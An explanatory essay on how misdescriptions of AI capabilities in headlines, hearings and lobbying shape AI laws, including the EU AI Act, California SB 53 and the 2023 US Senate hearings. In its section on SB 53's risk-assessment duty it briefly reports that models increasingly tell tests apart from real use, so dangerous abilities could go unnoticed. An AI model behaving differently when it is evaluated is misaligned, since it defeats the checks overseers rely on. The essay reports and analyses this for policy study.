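# How misdescriptions of AI capabilities in public debate shape AI legislation

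## What is a capability misdescription, and where in a law can it end up?

Artificial intelligence law is the growing body of statutes and official guidance that governments have written specifically for AI. The most extensive example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. In the United States, much of the activity has come from the states. For example, California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which covers the most advanced AI models, on 29 September 2025.

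The drafters of such a law have to describe a technology that most legislators know second-hand and that changes while the draft is being negotiated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter recount in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024), and how to regulate such systems became one of the most disputed points in the negotiations.

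Legislators learn what AI can do from headlines, hearings, lobbyists and company announcements, and some of what they learn is wrong. A capability misdescription is a public statement about what AI systems can do, or what they need to do it, that the evidence available at the time did not support. The term covers honest mistakes as well as sales pitches.

### The vocabulary

The common terms describe different properties of a model, so several can apply to the same model. Generative AI is AI that produces content such as text, images, audio or video. An app that draws a birthday card from a typed request is generative, whether or not it can do anything else.

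A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and the EU AI Act uses the term as a legal category. The model inside ChatGPT, for example, can translate a letter, explain a tax form and repair a spreadsheet formula. Many general-purpose models are also generative, and Recital 99 of the AI Act calls large generative models "a typical example" of a general-purpose model. But the two categories don't match exactly, which causes problems.

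A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. For example, an online shop might license one from a developer and turn it into a customer-service chat window. Several US laws use the term "foundation model", which in practice covers much the same models as "general-purpose".

In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. GPT-5 was one when OpenAI released it in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it. Several US states instead define the term by a fixed number. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model above that threshold remains a frontier model under the statute even after better ones arrive, until somebody amends the number.

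Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer's computers perform while training a model. Training a language model with about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, typically takes around 10^23 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

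Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are harder to illustrate, because there is no product that everyone agrees is either. AGI is a contested term for AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, such as a program that might do an accountant's job as well as a translator's. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains, such as a program that could outdo the whole research staff of a drug company and also a whole law firm. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use a similar threshold. Their superintelligence would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem. They exclude AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go program, because it only plays Go. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the literature for often treating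 AGI and superintelligence as interchangeable.

### Five kinds of misdescription

Categories of AI with similar names are easy to confuse. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news story on a German technology site, describes general-purpose AI as "models and systems of general artificial intelligence". That phrase refers to a hypothetical technology, but general-purpose AI includes chatbots already on the market. It may be a translation error, but a reader of the English text would not know.

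A swap can also be official policy, as when President Trump ordered all US departments and agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the president calling it "a much more accurate term". By any of the usual definitions it is less accurate, because it gives the name of a hypothetical technology to every AI system the government owns. Officials have adopted it anyway. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes the Homeland Security secretary correcting a reporter who had asked whether AI was behind a nationwide grounding of flights. The new name would matter a good deal if a statute ever attached duties to "super intelligence". A court that used the ordinary meaning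 might find that the duties applied to nothing, while an agency that used the order's meaning might apply them even to a spam filter.

People who complain of AI hype usually mean overstatements of what systems can already do. In 2023 Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut tweeted, "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opened *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* with the episode. A language model learns patterns from the text its developers feed it, including text about chemistry, so "taught itself" credits the software with an initiative that nobody had shown. Test scores can mislead less obviously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that results on standard tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real work.

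The unevenness of AI's abilities also makes them easy to understate. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" because systems that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025 still had trouble counting objects in a picture. A speaker who mentions only the counting can make AI sound like a toy. By 2026 that impression was badly out of date. Genewein and colleagues report, for example, that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could let an ordinary user seize control of a machine. A legislator weighing a cybersecurity rule may hear that chatbots merely predict the next word, which is true of how they work, and wrongly conclude that they can't do such things.

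Stating a forecast as a fact removes its uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically. A witness who tells a committee that machines will outthink every expert by 2030 presents one of these possibilities as certain and leaves out the others, as does a witness who says progress has stalled.

Treating a proxy for ability as ability itself is a subtler error, because the proxy is often a decent one. A California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 refers to "the most powerful and expensive models" and identifies their developers by the extraordinary amount of compute they use. That was a fair enough description of the market in 2025, but the relationship between compute and ability changes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about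 threefold a year, perhaps sixfold, so a fixed compute threshold corresponds to more ability each year.

A speaker can also mislead without saying anything false. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine words such as "hallucination", "reasoning" and "alignment", which have a narrow technical sense and a rich everyday one. They coin "glosslighting" for the practice of letting the audience hear the everyday sense, then falling back on the technical one when challenged. Their best example is "alignment", which in policy talk suggests harmony between machines and human values but in a laboratory may mean good performance on a narrow proxy for those values. If a company tells a committee that its model is "aligned" because it does well on the proxy, it has misdescribed the model, since the committee will understand the word in its everyday sense.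 "Reasoning" is a weaker example than it used to be, because AI systems now produce mathematical proofs that a computer can check line by line.

### Disagreements and failed forecasts

Two people can contradict each other about AI without either misdescribing it. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, which others disputed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the two sides largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

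Definitions of AGI differ enough that people can agree on what a system does and still disagree on whether it is AGI. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues require only the performance of a median person on most such tasks. A system that matched the median person on three-quarters of them would be AGI under the second definition but not the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent dispute over when AGI will arrive to differences like this one. It is therefore useful to ask whether speakers disagree about what a system does or about what to call it. Disagreement about the name is honest as long as each speaker makes clear which definition they are using. There is some reason to doubt that they do, since *Definitional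 alignment before capability alignment* observes that the big developers circulate definitions suited to their own plans.

A failed forecast is also not a misdescription, provided the forecaster gave honest odds and had grounds for them. A statement should be judged by the evidence at the time it was made, so a claim can be a misdescription even if it later becomes true. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably finish some half-hour programming tasks by early 2026, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year before. Somebody who told a legislature in early 2025 that agents could already do the half-hour tasks was misdescribing them.

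### Where a description does its work

A description of AI can appear in several parts of a law, and the damage a wrong one does depends on where it appears. Many laws open with passages that explain the reasons for them, called findings in American laws and recitals in European ones. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature cites the concern that advanced AI could enable hacking and biological attacks or escape human control. These passages impose no obligations, but regulators can rely on them. Under Recital 98 of the AI Act, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are based partly on that recital. Their working test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or make images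 or video from text.

Definitions come next and set what the law is about. A threshold is a number or test that decides which systems or companies the duties cover. SB 53 has one threshold for models, 10^26 operations, and another for companies, annual revenue above $500 million. Companies above the revenue threshold have heavier duties.

A risk tier is a legal class of systems with its own level of duties. Gstrein and colleagues describe four in the AI Act: banned uses, high risk, limited risk, and uses with no specific obligations. The tiers depend on a system's purpose, and Gstrein and colleagues note that general-purpose AI fits them badly because it has no single purpose. The Act therefore has a separate class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to it if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

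Even a legal duty can contain an implicit description of AI. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which presupposes that such assessments work. Bengio and colleagues are less sure, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a dangerous ability could therefore go undetected. AGORA's text of SB 53 also addresses misdescription directly, by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

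A link between a doubtful claim in a newspaper and a clause in a statute is documented when the legal text or the drafting record shows that legislators relied on the claim. It is plausible when timing and wording fit but no record confirms it, and unshown when the only evidence is similar wording. Each grade applies only to a particular claim and a particular clause. SB 53's findings, for example, cite testimony from legislative hearings as reflecting the advances in AI that the act addresses. That documents the testimony's influence on the law's purpose, but not that anything a witness said produced the figure of 10^26.

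### Gap and overreach, with four systems

A gap is a system that poses the risk a law is aimed at but falls outside its text. Overreach is the reverse, a system that does not pose the risk but is caught by the text. Four systems make the difference concrete:

- a speech transcriber, which turns recordings into text and does nothing else
- the large model behind a chatbot
- a specialised biology model that predicts the structure of molecules
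- a credit-scoring model that estimates whether a borrower will repay

Suppose that training took 10^24 FLOP each for the transcriber and the biology model, 3 × 10^26 for the chatbot model, and far less than 10^24 for the credit scorer. Suppose also that legislators are deciding whether to write a rule for "generative AI", "general-purpose AI" or "large models", and have not decided what counts as "large".

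| System | "Generative AI" | "General-purpose AI" | "Large": over 10^23 FLOP | "Large": over 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber | Caught | Not caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Chatbot model | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Biology model | Depends on wording | Disputed | Caught | Not caught |
| Credit-scoring model | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |

The transcriber generates text, so a rule for generative AI, read literally, covers it. The European Commission's guidelines discuss almost the same case, a transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. The model meets the Commission's numerical test for general-purpose AI, but the Commission excludes it from that category if transcribing is all it does well.

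The biology model is hard to classify. A rule that lists text, images, audio and video would not cover a model that predicts molecules, but a rule that covers "content" of any sort might. The term "general-purpose" is also hard to apply. The Commission's guidelines exclude a model that can only simulate physical systems, whatever its size, and would presumably exclude a narrow biology model too. Bengio and colleagues, however, count AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, two well-known biology models, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to many biological tasks. Both positions are defensible, but a legislator who took the word from one source and the examples from the other would end up with an inconsistent rule.

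Whether each of these results is a gap or an overreach depends on the law's purpose. A law meant to keep AI from helping novices make biological weapons should cover the chatbot model, since several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their testing could not rule out that kind of help. It should not cover the transcriber, so both the generative rule and the 10^23 rule overreach. Raising the threshold to 10^26 excludes the transcriber but also the biology model, which may leave a gap. Whether it does is uncertain because most biology models may be harmless. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report by Bengio and colleagues, gives the share of high-performing biological AI tools with misuse potential as 23%. A rule covering every biology model would therefore also overreach.

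If the law is about unfair lending, none of the three rules covers the credit scorer, the only system in the set built to judge borrowers, while the generative rule covers a transcriber that makes no lending decisions. Changing the compute threshold would not fix this. A rule for systems used to decide who gets credit would cover the scorer, however small it was.

A gap in a law is not in itself evidence that somebody misled the legislators. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need a separate law. It says it left them out for now to avoid burdening smaller companies. If such a model turned out to be dangerous next year, the law would have a gap that the Legislature had foreseen.

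## How do claims about AI get from headlines and testimony into bills?

Claims about AI reach legislators mainly through the press and social media, through hearings, and through papers from lobbyists and campaign groups. A claim can also shape a bill without the drafter ever hearing it, when the drafter copies a definition based on it from an earlier bill. Records from the US Senate's first hearings on rules for AI, in 2023, are detailed enough to trace some claims from the person who made them to the senator who repeated them.

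### The routes

Claims about AI reach legislators fastest through news coverage. A research team reports a result, a journalist shortens it to a headline, and a legislator reads the headline. Caveats can be lost even before a journalist sees the paper, because its title may leave them out. LaCroix and colleagues describe an influential paper on "chain-of-thought" prompting, which means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The researchers leave open in the text whether the network is really reasoning, but their title states that the technique "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models".

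Hearings put claims on the record, where anyone can check them later. The most useful example is the 16 May 2023 hearing before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, transcribed in the committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Three witnesses testified under oath: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of contemporary AI. Marcus also brought in press coverage, attaching to his testimony a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Help! My Political Beliefs Were Altered by a Chatbot!" He included the unpublished study behind it, which he told the senators had not yet been peer reviewed.

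Several senators had also tried the products themselves. Amy Klobuchar's office asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the reply sent voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. This test was decent evidence of a real fault. Other trials were less rigorous. Mazie Hirono described an AI-made song in the style of the band BTS but wasn't sure which company's system had produced it.

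The influence of lobbying papers is harder to trace. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, added ten documents to its printed record, from computing societies, campaign groups, a trade association, the image-generator company Stability AI and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. One of them, a report by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, runs to more than 1,200 pages, so its presence in the record is weak evidence that any senator read it. The letter from the engineers' organisation IEEE-USA is dated six days after the hearing, so it can't have prompted any of the questions.

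Some of the most important conversations probably leave no transcript. Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting privately with senators. John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman to send him details of the tests that a dangerous model should have to pass, and Altman agreed. If a bill adopted such a list, a company would have written the law's description of its own products. The description might well be good, since the company knows its products best, but a reader of the statute couldn't tell where it came from.

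Copying is different because a drafter can adopt a provision without the claim behind it. Several US states define a frontier model by the same figure, 10^26 operations. A drafter in the second or third state can take the number from an earlier law without asking why the earlier legislature chose it. The copy is then good evidence that one law influenced another, but no evidence that the drafter believed whatever claim lay behind the original. Copying also repeats any mistake in the original, and each legislature then has to correct its own text.

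### A test for influence

A senator who hears a claim in May and sponsors a bill in June may have got the idea somewhere else. Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the claim come first? Nobody can have relied on a statement made after the clause was already on paper.
2. Did a drafter or sponsor repeat it, for example in the bill's findings, a committee report or a speech introducing the bill?
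3. Did the text change? Where earlier drafts exist, this means comparing them. Where the bill is new, it means asking whether the clause does what the claim would call for.
4. Could something else explain the change, such as a compromise between parties, ease of enforcement, or lobbying by firms with a stake in the wording?

The answers determine which of three grades a link gets. A link is documented if the answers to the first three questions are yes and the drafter or sponsor gave the claim as a reason. If the answer to the second question is not yes, the link is at best plausible. If the only evidence is a resemblance between the claim and the bill, the link is unshown.

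When a sponsor has said that a claim prompted the bill, that statement is still evidence of a link even if there is another explanation, though the other explanation may mean that the bill would have existed anyway. Without such a statement, if another explanation accounts for the clause just as well, the only evidence left is the clause's resemblance to the claim, and the link goes from plausible to unshown.

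A bill on Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, shows how testimony can shape legislation. At the May hearing, Lindsey Graham pressed the witnesses on whether the law protected AI companies. Altman said he didn't think it was "even the right framework", and Marcus distinguished reproducing content, as a social network does, from generating it. The transcript of the next hearing, on 25 July 2023, is another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In it, Blumenthal recalled that panelists had said Section 230 should not apply to AI. "Based on that feedback," he said, he and Josh Hawley of Missouri had introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act.

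The sponsor's own words document that link. The testimony also described the technology fairly, since a chatbot does compose its answers, but a grade measures influence, not accuracy. The fourth question still matters here because both sponsors already leaned toward the idea. Blumenthal told the May hearing that he had advocated abolishing Section 230 some fifteen years earlier, and Hawley remarked that excluding generative AI from it would be easy. The witnesses may have mainly made them more confident, rather than given them the idea.

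### Two viral claims of spring 2023

Two striking claims about self-taught machines had spread online before the May hearing. One came from Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, who tweeted in late March that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". Melanie Mitchell notes in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that Murphy did not usually comment on AI and had obviously seen something that disturbed him. In the full tweet, quoted by Gizmodo (2023), Murphy wrote that chemistry "wasn't built into the model" and that nobody had programmed it in. He said ChatGPT "decided to teach itself", then offered its knowledge to anyone who asked.

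Part of this is roughly right. Nobody at OpenAI wrote out the rules of chemistry in code, because developers don't build language models that way. But "decided" is wrong, because OpenAI chose to train the model on text that included chemistry.

Some of the corrections were also inaccurate. VICE reported that virtually every word of the claim was wrong, which is too harsh on the sentence about programming. It also quoted a note that Twitter users had attached to the tweet, calling ChatGPT "a system of averages". That is a poor description, because an average of everything written about chemistry would not answer a question about a particular molecule. Altman's written testimony to the Senate has a better short description, that the models work by predicting the next likely word in response to a request, and then each word after that. A legislator who had believed Murphy and then read the note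 would have gone from overestimating ChatGPT to underestimating it.

The second claim came from the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, which visited Google in April 2023. The published text of the report, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), introduces chatbots alongside "machines that can teach themselves superhuman skills". According to BuzzFeed News, the presenter, Scott Pelley, said that a Google program had "adapted on its own" after somebody prompted it in Bengali, which it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that with very little prompting it could now translate "all of Bengali".

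Google's own researchers had already published evidence against the claim that its language model PaLM had learned Bengali without being trained on it. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed to their paper on the model. Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's training data, which in a collection of a hundred billion words would be 26 million words. A model's ability to cope with prompts in a language it has seen on that scale is interesting but not mysterious.

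Other critics objected to the wording. AIwire (2023) reports that the linguist Emily Bender called the phrase "all of Bengali" disingenuous and asked how anyone could test it. The broadcast also left viewers unsure which program it was describing. CBS told The Daily Beast that the passage was about PaLM, not Google's public chatbot, Bard.

No bill's sponsor is known to have relied on either claim, and neither came up at the May hearing, although the senators had chances to raise both. Alex Padilla of California asked the witnesses how well their models handled languages other than English, a natural moment to mention the claim that a machine had learned Bengali by itself. Altman described nearly the opposite, saying that OpenAI had worked with the government of Iceland to make sure its model included Icelandic. The hearing came closest to Murphy's theme when Blumenthal asked Marcus about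 "self-awareness, self-learning", abilities that Marcus had earlier said machines did not have. Marcus answered that current systems showed some modest self-improvement and that much more might come in two years or in twenty.

So neither link has been shown. Murphy's case is more informative because he could have written his belief into a bill himself. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, describes him two years later arguing for more regulation on different grounds, accusing AI companies of racing to deploy "job-killing AGI". That charge doesn't depend on the belief that ChatGPT decided to study chemistry.

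Experts who spoke to Gizmodo had worried that alarm like Murphy's would distract legislators from data regulation and transparency. There was little sign of this at the May hearing, where senators spent much of their time on privacy, copyright, election misinformation and what companies should disclose.

### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording that sounded like him, lamenting what happens when technology outpaces regulation. He then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his floor speeches had produced the voice, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. This was hard to fault as a description of what AI could do, because the senators heard the result. He also read out ChatGPT's explanation of its choice of themes and called the "apparent reasoning" impressive. The word "apparent" was sensible, because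 a language model asked for its reasons will give a plausible account that may have little to do with how it produced the text.

The voice-cloning demonstration reinforced fears about capabilities it did not show. In July, Blumenthal said that it had deeply frightened many people and supported the fears he had been hearing in Connecticut. He said the image that gripped people was of a device out of control, replicating itself and perhaps creating viruses. Voice cloning is evidence that AI can be used for impersonation fraud, which he had also mentioned in May, but it is not evidence that AI can replicate itself.

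In his first round of questions, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman as having written that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then misread this warning about human extinction as one about unemployment, saying Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

Altman did not correct him. He answered the question about jobs, saying that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and that it was good at tasks but not at whole jobs. After giving his own view on employment, Marcus said that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Asked again, Altman said he feared the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" in many ways, which was much vaguer than the sentence Blumenthal had read out. By the July hearing,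 Blumenthal had dropped the misreading and spoke of human extinction and job loss as separate dangers.

Marcus also corrected Hawley, who said that about a thousand technology leaders had called for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus, who had signed the letter, pointed out that some 27,000 people had signed by then, and that it asked for a pause only on systems like GPT-5 and supported or left alone all other research. Hawley adjusted his question at once. But in July Blumenthal, who had chaired the hearing, dismissed the idea "that we should pause AI development" without mentioning the narrower proposal. The letter concerned a policy and not an ability of AI, so this isn't a capability misdescription, but it shows that a correction made on the record may not last, even when the chairman hears it.

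The scope of Altman's licensing proposal changed depending on who was questioning him. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government might license models "above a threshold of capabilities". When Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence, he simply agreed. When Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover such a vast technology, he told her that it was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for later, as AI gets closer to AGI.

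Near the end of the hearing, Senator Peter Welch of Vermont compared AI to nuclear reactors and said that you don't build an AI system without a licence. Altman called it a great analogy. Read literally, Welch's rule would require a licence for a spam filter. Minutes earlier, Altman had told him that the regulatory pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source developers. Welch may well have had that in mind. But a bill drafted from his sentence alone would have overreached considerably, and its drafters could have cited Altman's agreement in support.

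Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked how to define what the law regulates, a question every drafter has to answer. Altman said the easiest way, though he wasn't sure it was the best, was to set a threshold for the amount of computing that goes into a model. That threshold would have to change, and could go down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which he said was harder but "more accurate".

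Ossoff asked Altman which abilities should require a license. Altman asked to reply in writing but, when pressed, suggested the ability to persuade or manipulate people and the ability to help create new biological agents. The persuasion test fits badly with his answer to Hirono, because a licensing law with that threshold might have covered the models of 2023. Altman had told Hawley that these models' ability to manipulate and persuade was already one of his greatest concerns, and Marcus had just given the committee a report of chatbots changing people's opinions.

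Several US states chose a compute threshold after Altman testified, and California enacted SB 53 more than two years after he did. This timing is consistent with his having influenced them, but the hearing record alone does not show that he did. Drafters could have preferred a compute threshold because a number is simple to state and check. Altman gave the same reason himself, and a legislator who followed all of his advice would have kept looking for something better.

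### Do senators drop the caveats?

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed all six "Oversight of AI" hearings held in 2023 and 2024, which produced about 15 hours of recorded testimony. Topics included general rules for AI, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of former insiders. Leach first sorted the witnesses by affiliation to see whose interests were represented. Leach then did a thematic analysis, marking passages of one to six lines, grouping them into themes, and writing memos on the understandings of AI that participants seemed to share.

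Industry witnesses offered three narratives, and senators took up each of them. The first is that AI has tremendous potential benefits. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA spoke of advances that would "revolutionize" healthcare, education and other fields. The second is that AI is inevitable. Dally said that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, is the belief that American companies build American values into their products and that regulation should be light enough to keep them ahead of China.

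Leach argues, mainly from a pair of quotations, that senators often leave out the qualifications in industry testimony and speak as though the promised benefits were established. In May, Altman said that OpenAI was working on tools that might one day help with problems such as climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". In July, Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses" and listed curing cancer, treating diseases, screening X-rays and developing technology to help stop climate change.

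The transcripts weaken the impression, given by the two passages side by side, that a caveat disappeared in ten weeks. Leach's quotation stops partway through Blumenthal's sentence, which goes on to call these "potentially productive uses". Blumenthal had also begun that hearing by speaking of the "potential for benefits" in curing diseases. He did drop the plain statement that none of it worked yet, and he mixed hopes with at least one modest and practical use, reading X-rays. He therefore blurred the line between present and future uses, which is a milder fault than presenting a hope as fact.

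The order of events is also a problem for Leach's argument. Blumenthal mentioned the promise of curing cancer in his opening remarks on 16 May, before Altman spoke. Senator Dick Durbin's praise for the "enormous" potential of AI, another of Leach's examples, also comes from that day's opening statements. Neither senator had yet heard the testimony, so neither can have been removing its caveats. They may have picked up the idea in private meetings or from the press, and Durbin said only that he had "heard of the potential". The hearings probably reinforced a belief that senators already held.

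The finding still has some support. The pause letter's limits were mentioned in May but left out by July, and Welch's licence for every AI system was broader than anything Altman had asked for. These are better examples than the one about cancer, because in each case the qualified version was put on the record first, with the senator present.

Hearings are also worst at correcting promises about the future. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI hold political attention partly because they are set so far ahead that they are almost impossible to verify now. The paper is theoretical and traces no bill, but the contrast with the Bengali claim on *60 Minutes* supports its argument. One published percentage was enough to undercut that claim within days. No such figure exists for the claim that AI will one day help to cure cancer,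 and a senator who leaves out "one day" when repeating it is unlikely to be corrected.

Leach's larger argument is that the three narratives narrow what senators are willing to do. On inevitability, Leach says that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI development or limit the companies' power. Blumenthal did doubt that a pause would happen, but at the same hearing he proposed a regulatory agency, licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, outside testing and audits, and legal limits on some uses. Those measures would constrain the companies considerably. The evidence for AI nationalism is weak in a similar way. Leach quotes Klobuchar's phrase about an "American way of putting things in place" in building an argument about hands-off regulation, but in the transcript she is asking for guardrails, and for the United States to write its own instead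 of deferring to other countries.

Leach's witness counts are inconsistent. The total is 21 in the description of the method and in the appendix, but Leach later writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants". The appendix lists eight people only as tech industry. Adding Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom it lists under both academia and industry, gives ten, and counting everyone with a present or past industry label gives thirteen. Ten is a clear majority of sixteen but slightly under half of 21. Industry was certainly the largest group, but the abstract's word "overwhelmingly" is hard to justify except on the widest count.

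Leach's own description of AI is also open to challenge. The paper says that AI models do not learn or understand but "copy", and that their output mirrors existing work. Bengio had told the senators otherwise at the July hearing, in an answer about paying people for their data. He said the systems "are not just copying" but combine information from a great many sources. It is also hard to see what a model would be copying when it solves a new problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as systems had done by 2025. A senator who took the word "copy" literally could underestimate what the law has to deal with.

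For anyone interested in legislation, the study's most important limit is that it does not follow any claim from the hearings into the text of a bill. Leach shows which ideas were in circulation, and a reader can infer that they mattered, but that gets only as far as the second of the four questions above. Licensing comes closer to a real trail. Altman proposed it in May, Blumenthal had it on his list of rules in July, and in September, according to the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-154*, Blumenthal presented the hearings and a framework he and Hawley had written as a means to legislation. The idea may not have come from Altman alone, since Graham also argued for licences at the May hearing, by analogy with nuclear plants, and Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. The link to Altman's testimony is plausible. Blumenthal's July list did not include the restriction Altman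 gave Hirono, that licences were not meant for the models of the day.

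## Why do some laws define AI by comparison with humans?

A bill that licenses or tests AI has to define it, and the bill's duties apply only to systems that fit the definition. Drafters commonly define AI either by what the software does, such as making predictions from data, or by comparison with a person, as software that thinks or acts the way a human does. The comparison comes easily because, before computers, people called only humans and other animals intelligent. But it is also a claim about what AI can do, and it appears in the definition that determines which systems the law covers.

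### What researchers and policy documents mean by AI

The best evidence on who prefers which approach comes from *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020), which reports two surveys of AI researchers from 2019 and classifies the definitions in published policy documents. It uses a scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they compare it with a human being or with an ideal of correct performance. Under a human-thinking definition, a chess program is AI if it weighs moves roughly as human players do. Under an ideal-behaviour definition, it is AI if it picks good moves, however it finds them.

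In the first survey, a final sample of 98 researchers rated whether six technologies relied on AI. They mostly agreed. Most said that Apple's voice assistant Siri (93%), automated licence-plate readers (80%) and software that compares police booking photos (74%) did. Only 11% said the same of an infrared camera, and nobody did of binoculars. They were divided over the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% said relied on AI.

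The researchers could then write their own definition of AI, but only 18 did. Thirteen of them compared AI with an ideal standard rather than with humans. This is weak evidence for a general claim because the sample is small and the answers were hard to classify. The two people classifying them agreed on only 56% before discussion. The second survey, of 86 researchers, provides stronger evidence. Respondents picked the best from sample definitions, one of each type, and 65% chose a definition based on an ideal standard.

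Krafft and colleagues analysed 40 English-language documents on AI ethics and policy, selected from an inventory of 83 because they had "artificial intelligence" in the title. Of the definitions they found, 57% emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. A committee of the British House of Commons, for example, described software that could "simulate elements of human behaviour". Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

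The difference is real, but the paper's abstract overstates it by presenting AI researchers and policymakers as two opposing camps. More than four in ten of the policy definitions did not emphasise the comparison with humans, and about a third of the researchers in the second survey preferred definitions that did. One of the paper's examples of a definition based on human behaviour comes from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, while an example without the comparison comes from the European Commission. Many of the documents were not written by legislators, and some came from companies and campaign groups, so the sample is a better guide to what policymakers read than to what they enact.

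Krafft and colleagues also ran a cruder check, counting the definitions that contained the word "human". The word appeared in 62% of the definitions in the policy documents and 28% of those from researchers. That seems to confirm the result, but a definition can contain the word without comparing AI with humans. One example is the definition they recommend for policy use, which comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and describes a system that works toward "human-defined objectives".

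### Why the comparison suited machines that did not exist

A licence-plate reader turns a photograph of a car into a string of letters and numbers and checks it against a list. Few people would describe it as thinking like a human. In earlier work in Seattle, some of the same researchers found that city employees did not regard plate readers or photo-comparison software as AI. If the city passed an ordinance on "AI", those employees would have to decide which systems it covered, and they would probably leave out both, though most researchers would include them. The systems would be left out because of how the employees picture AI, even though nobody had decided to exempt the police.

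In 2019, the machines that fit human-likeness definitions of AI were mostly hypothetical. Krafft and colleagues therefore worried that such definitions would draw attention to distant dangers and away from software already in use. Among the researchers they surveyed, 83% agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant to AI and 82% agreed that economic inequality was, but only 42% agreed that threats to humanity's existence were.

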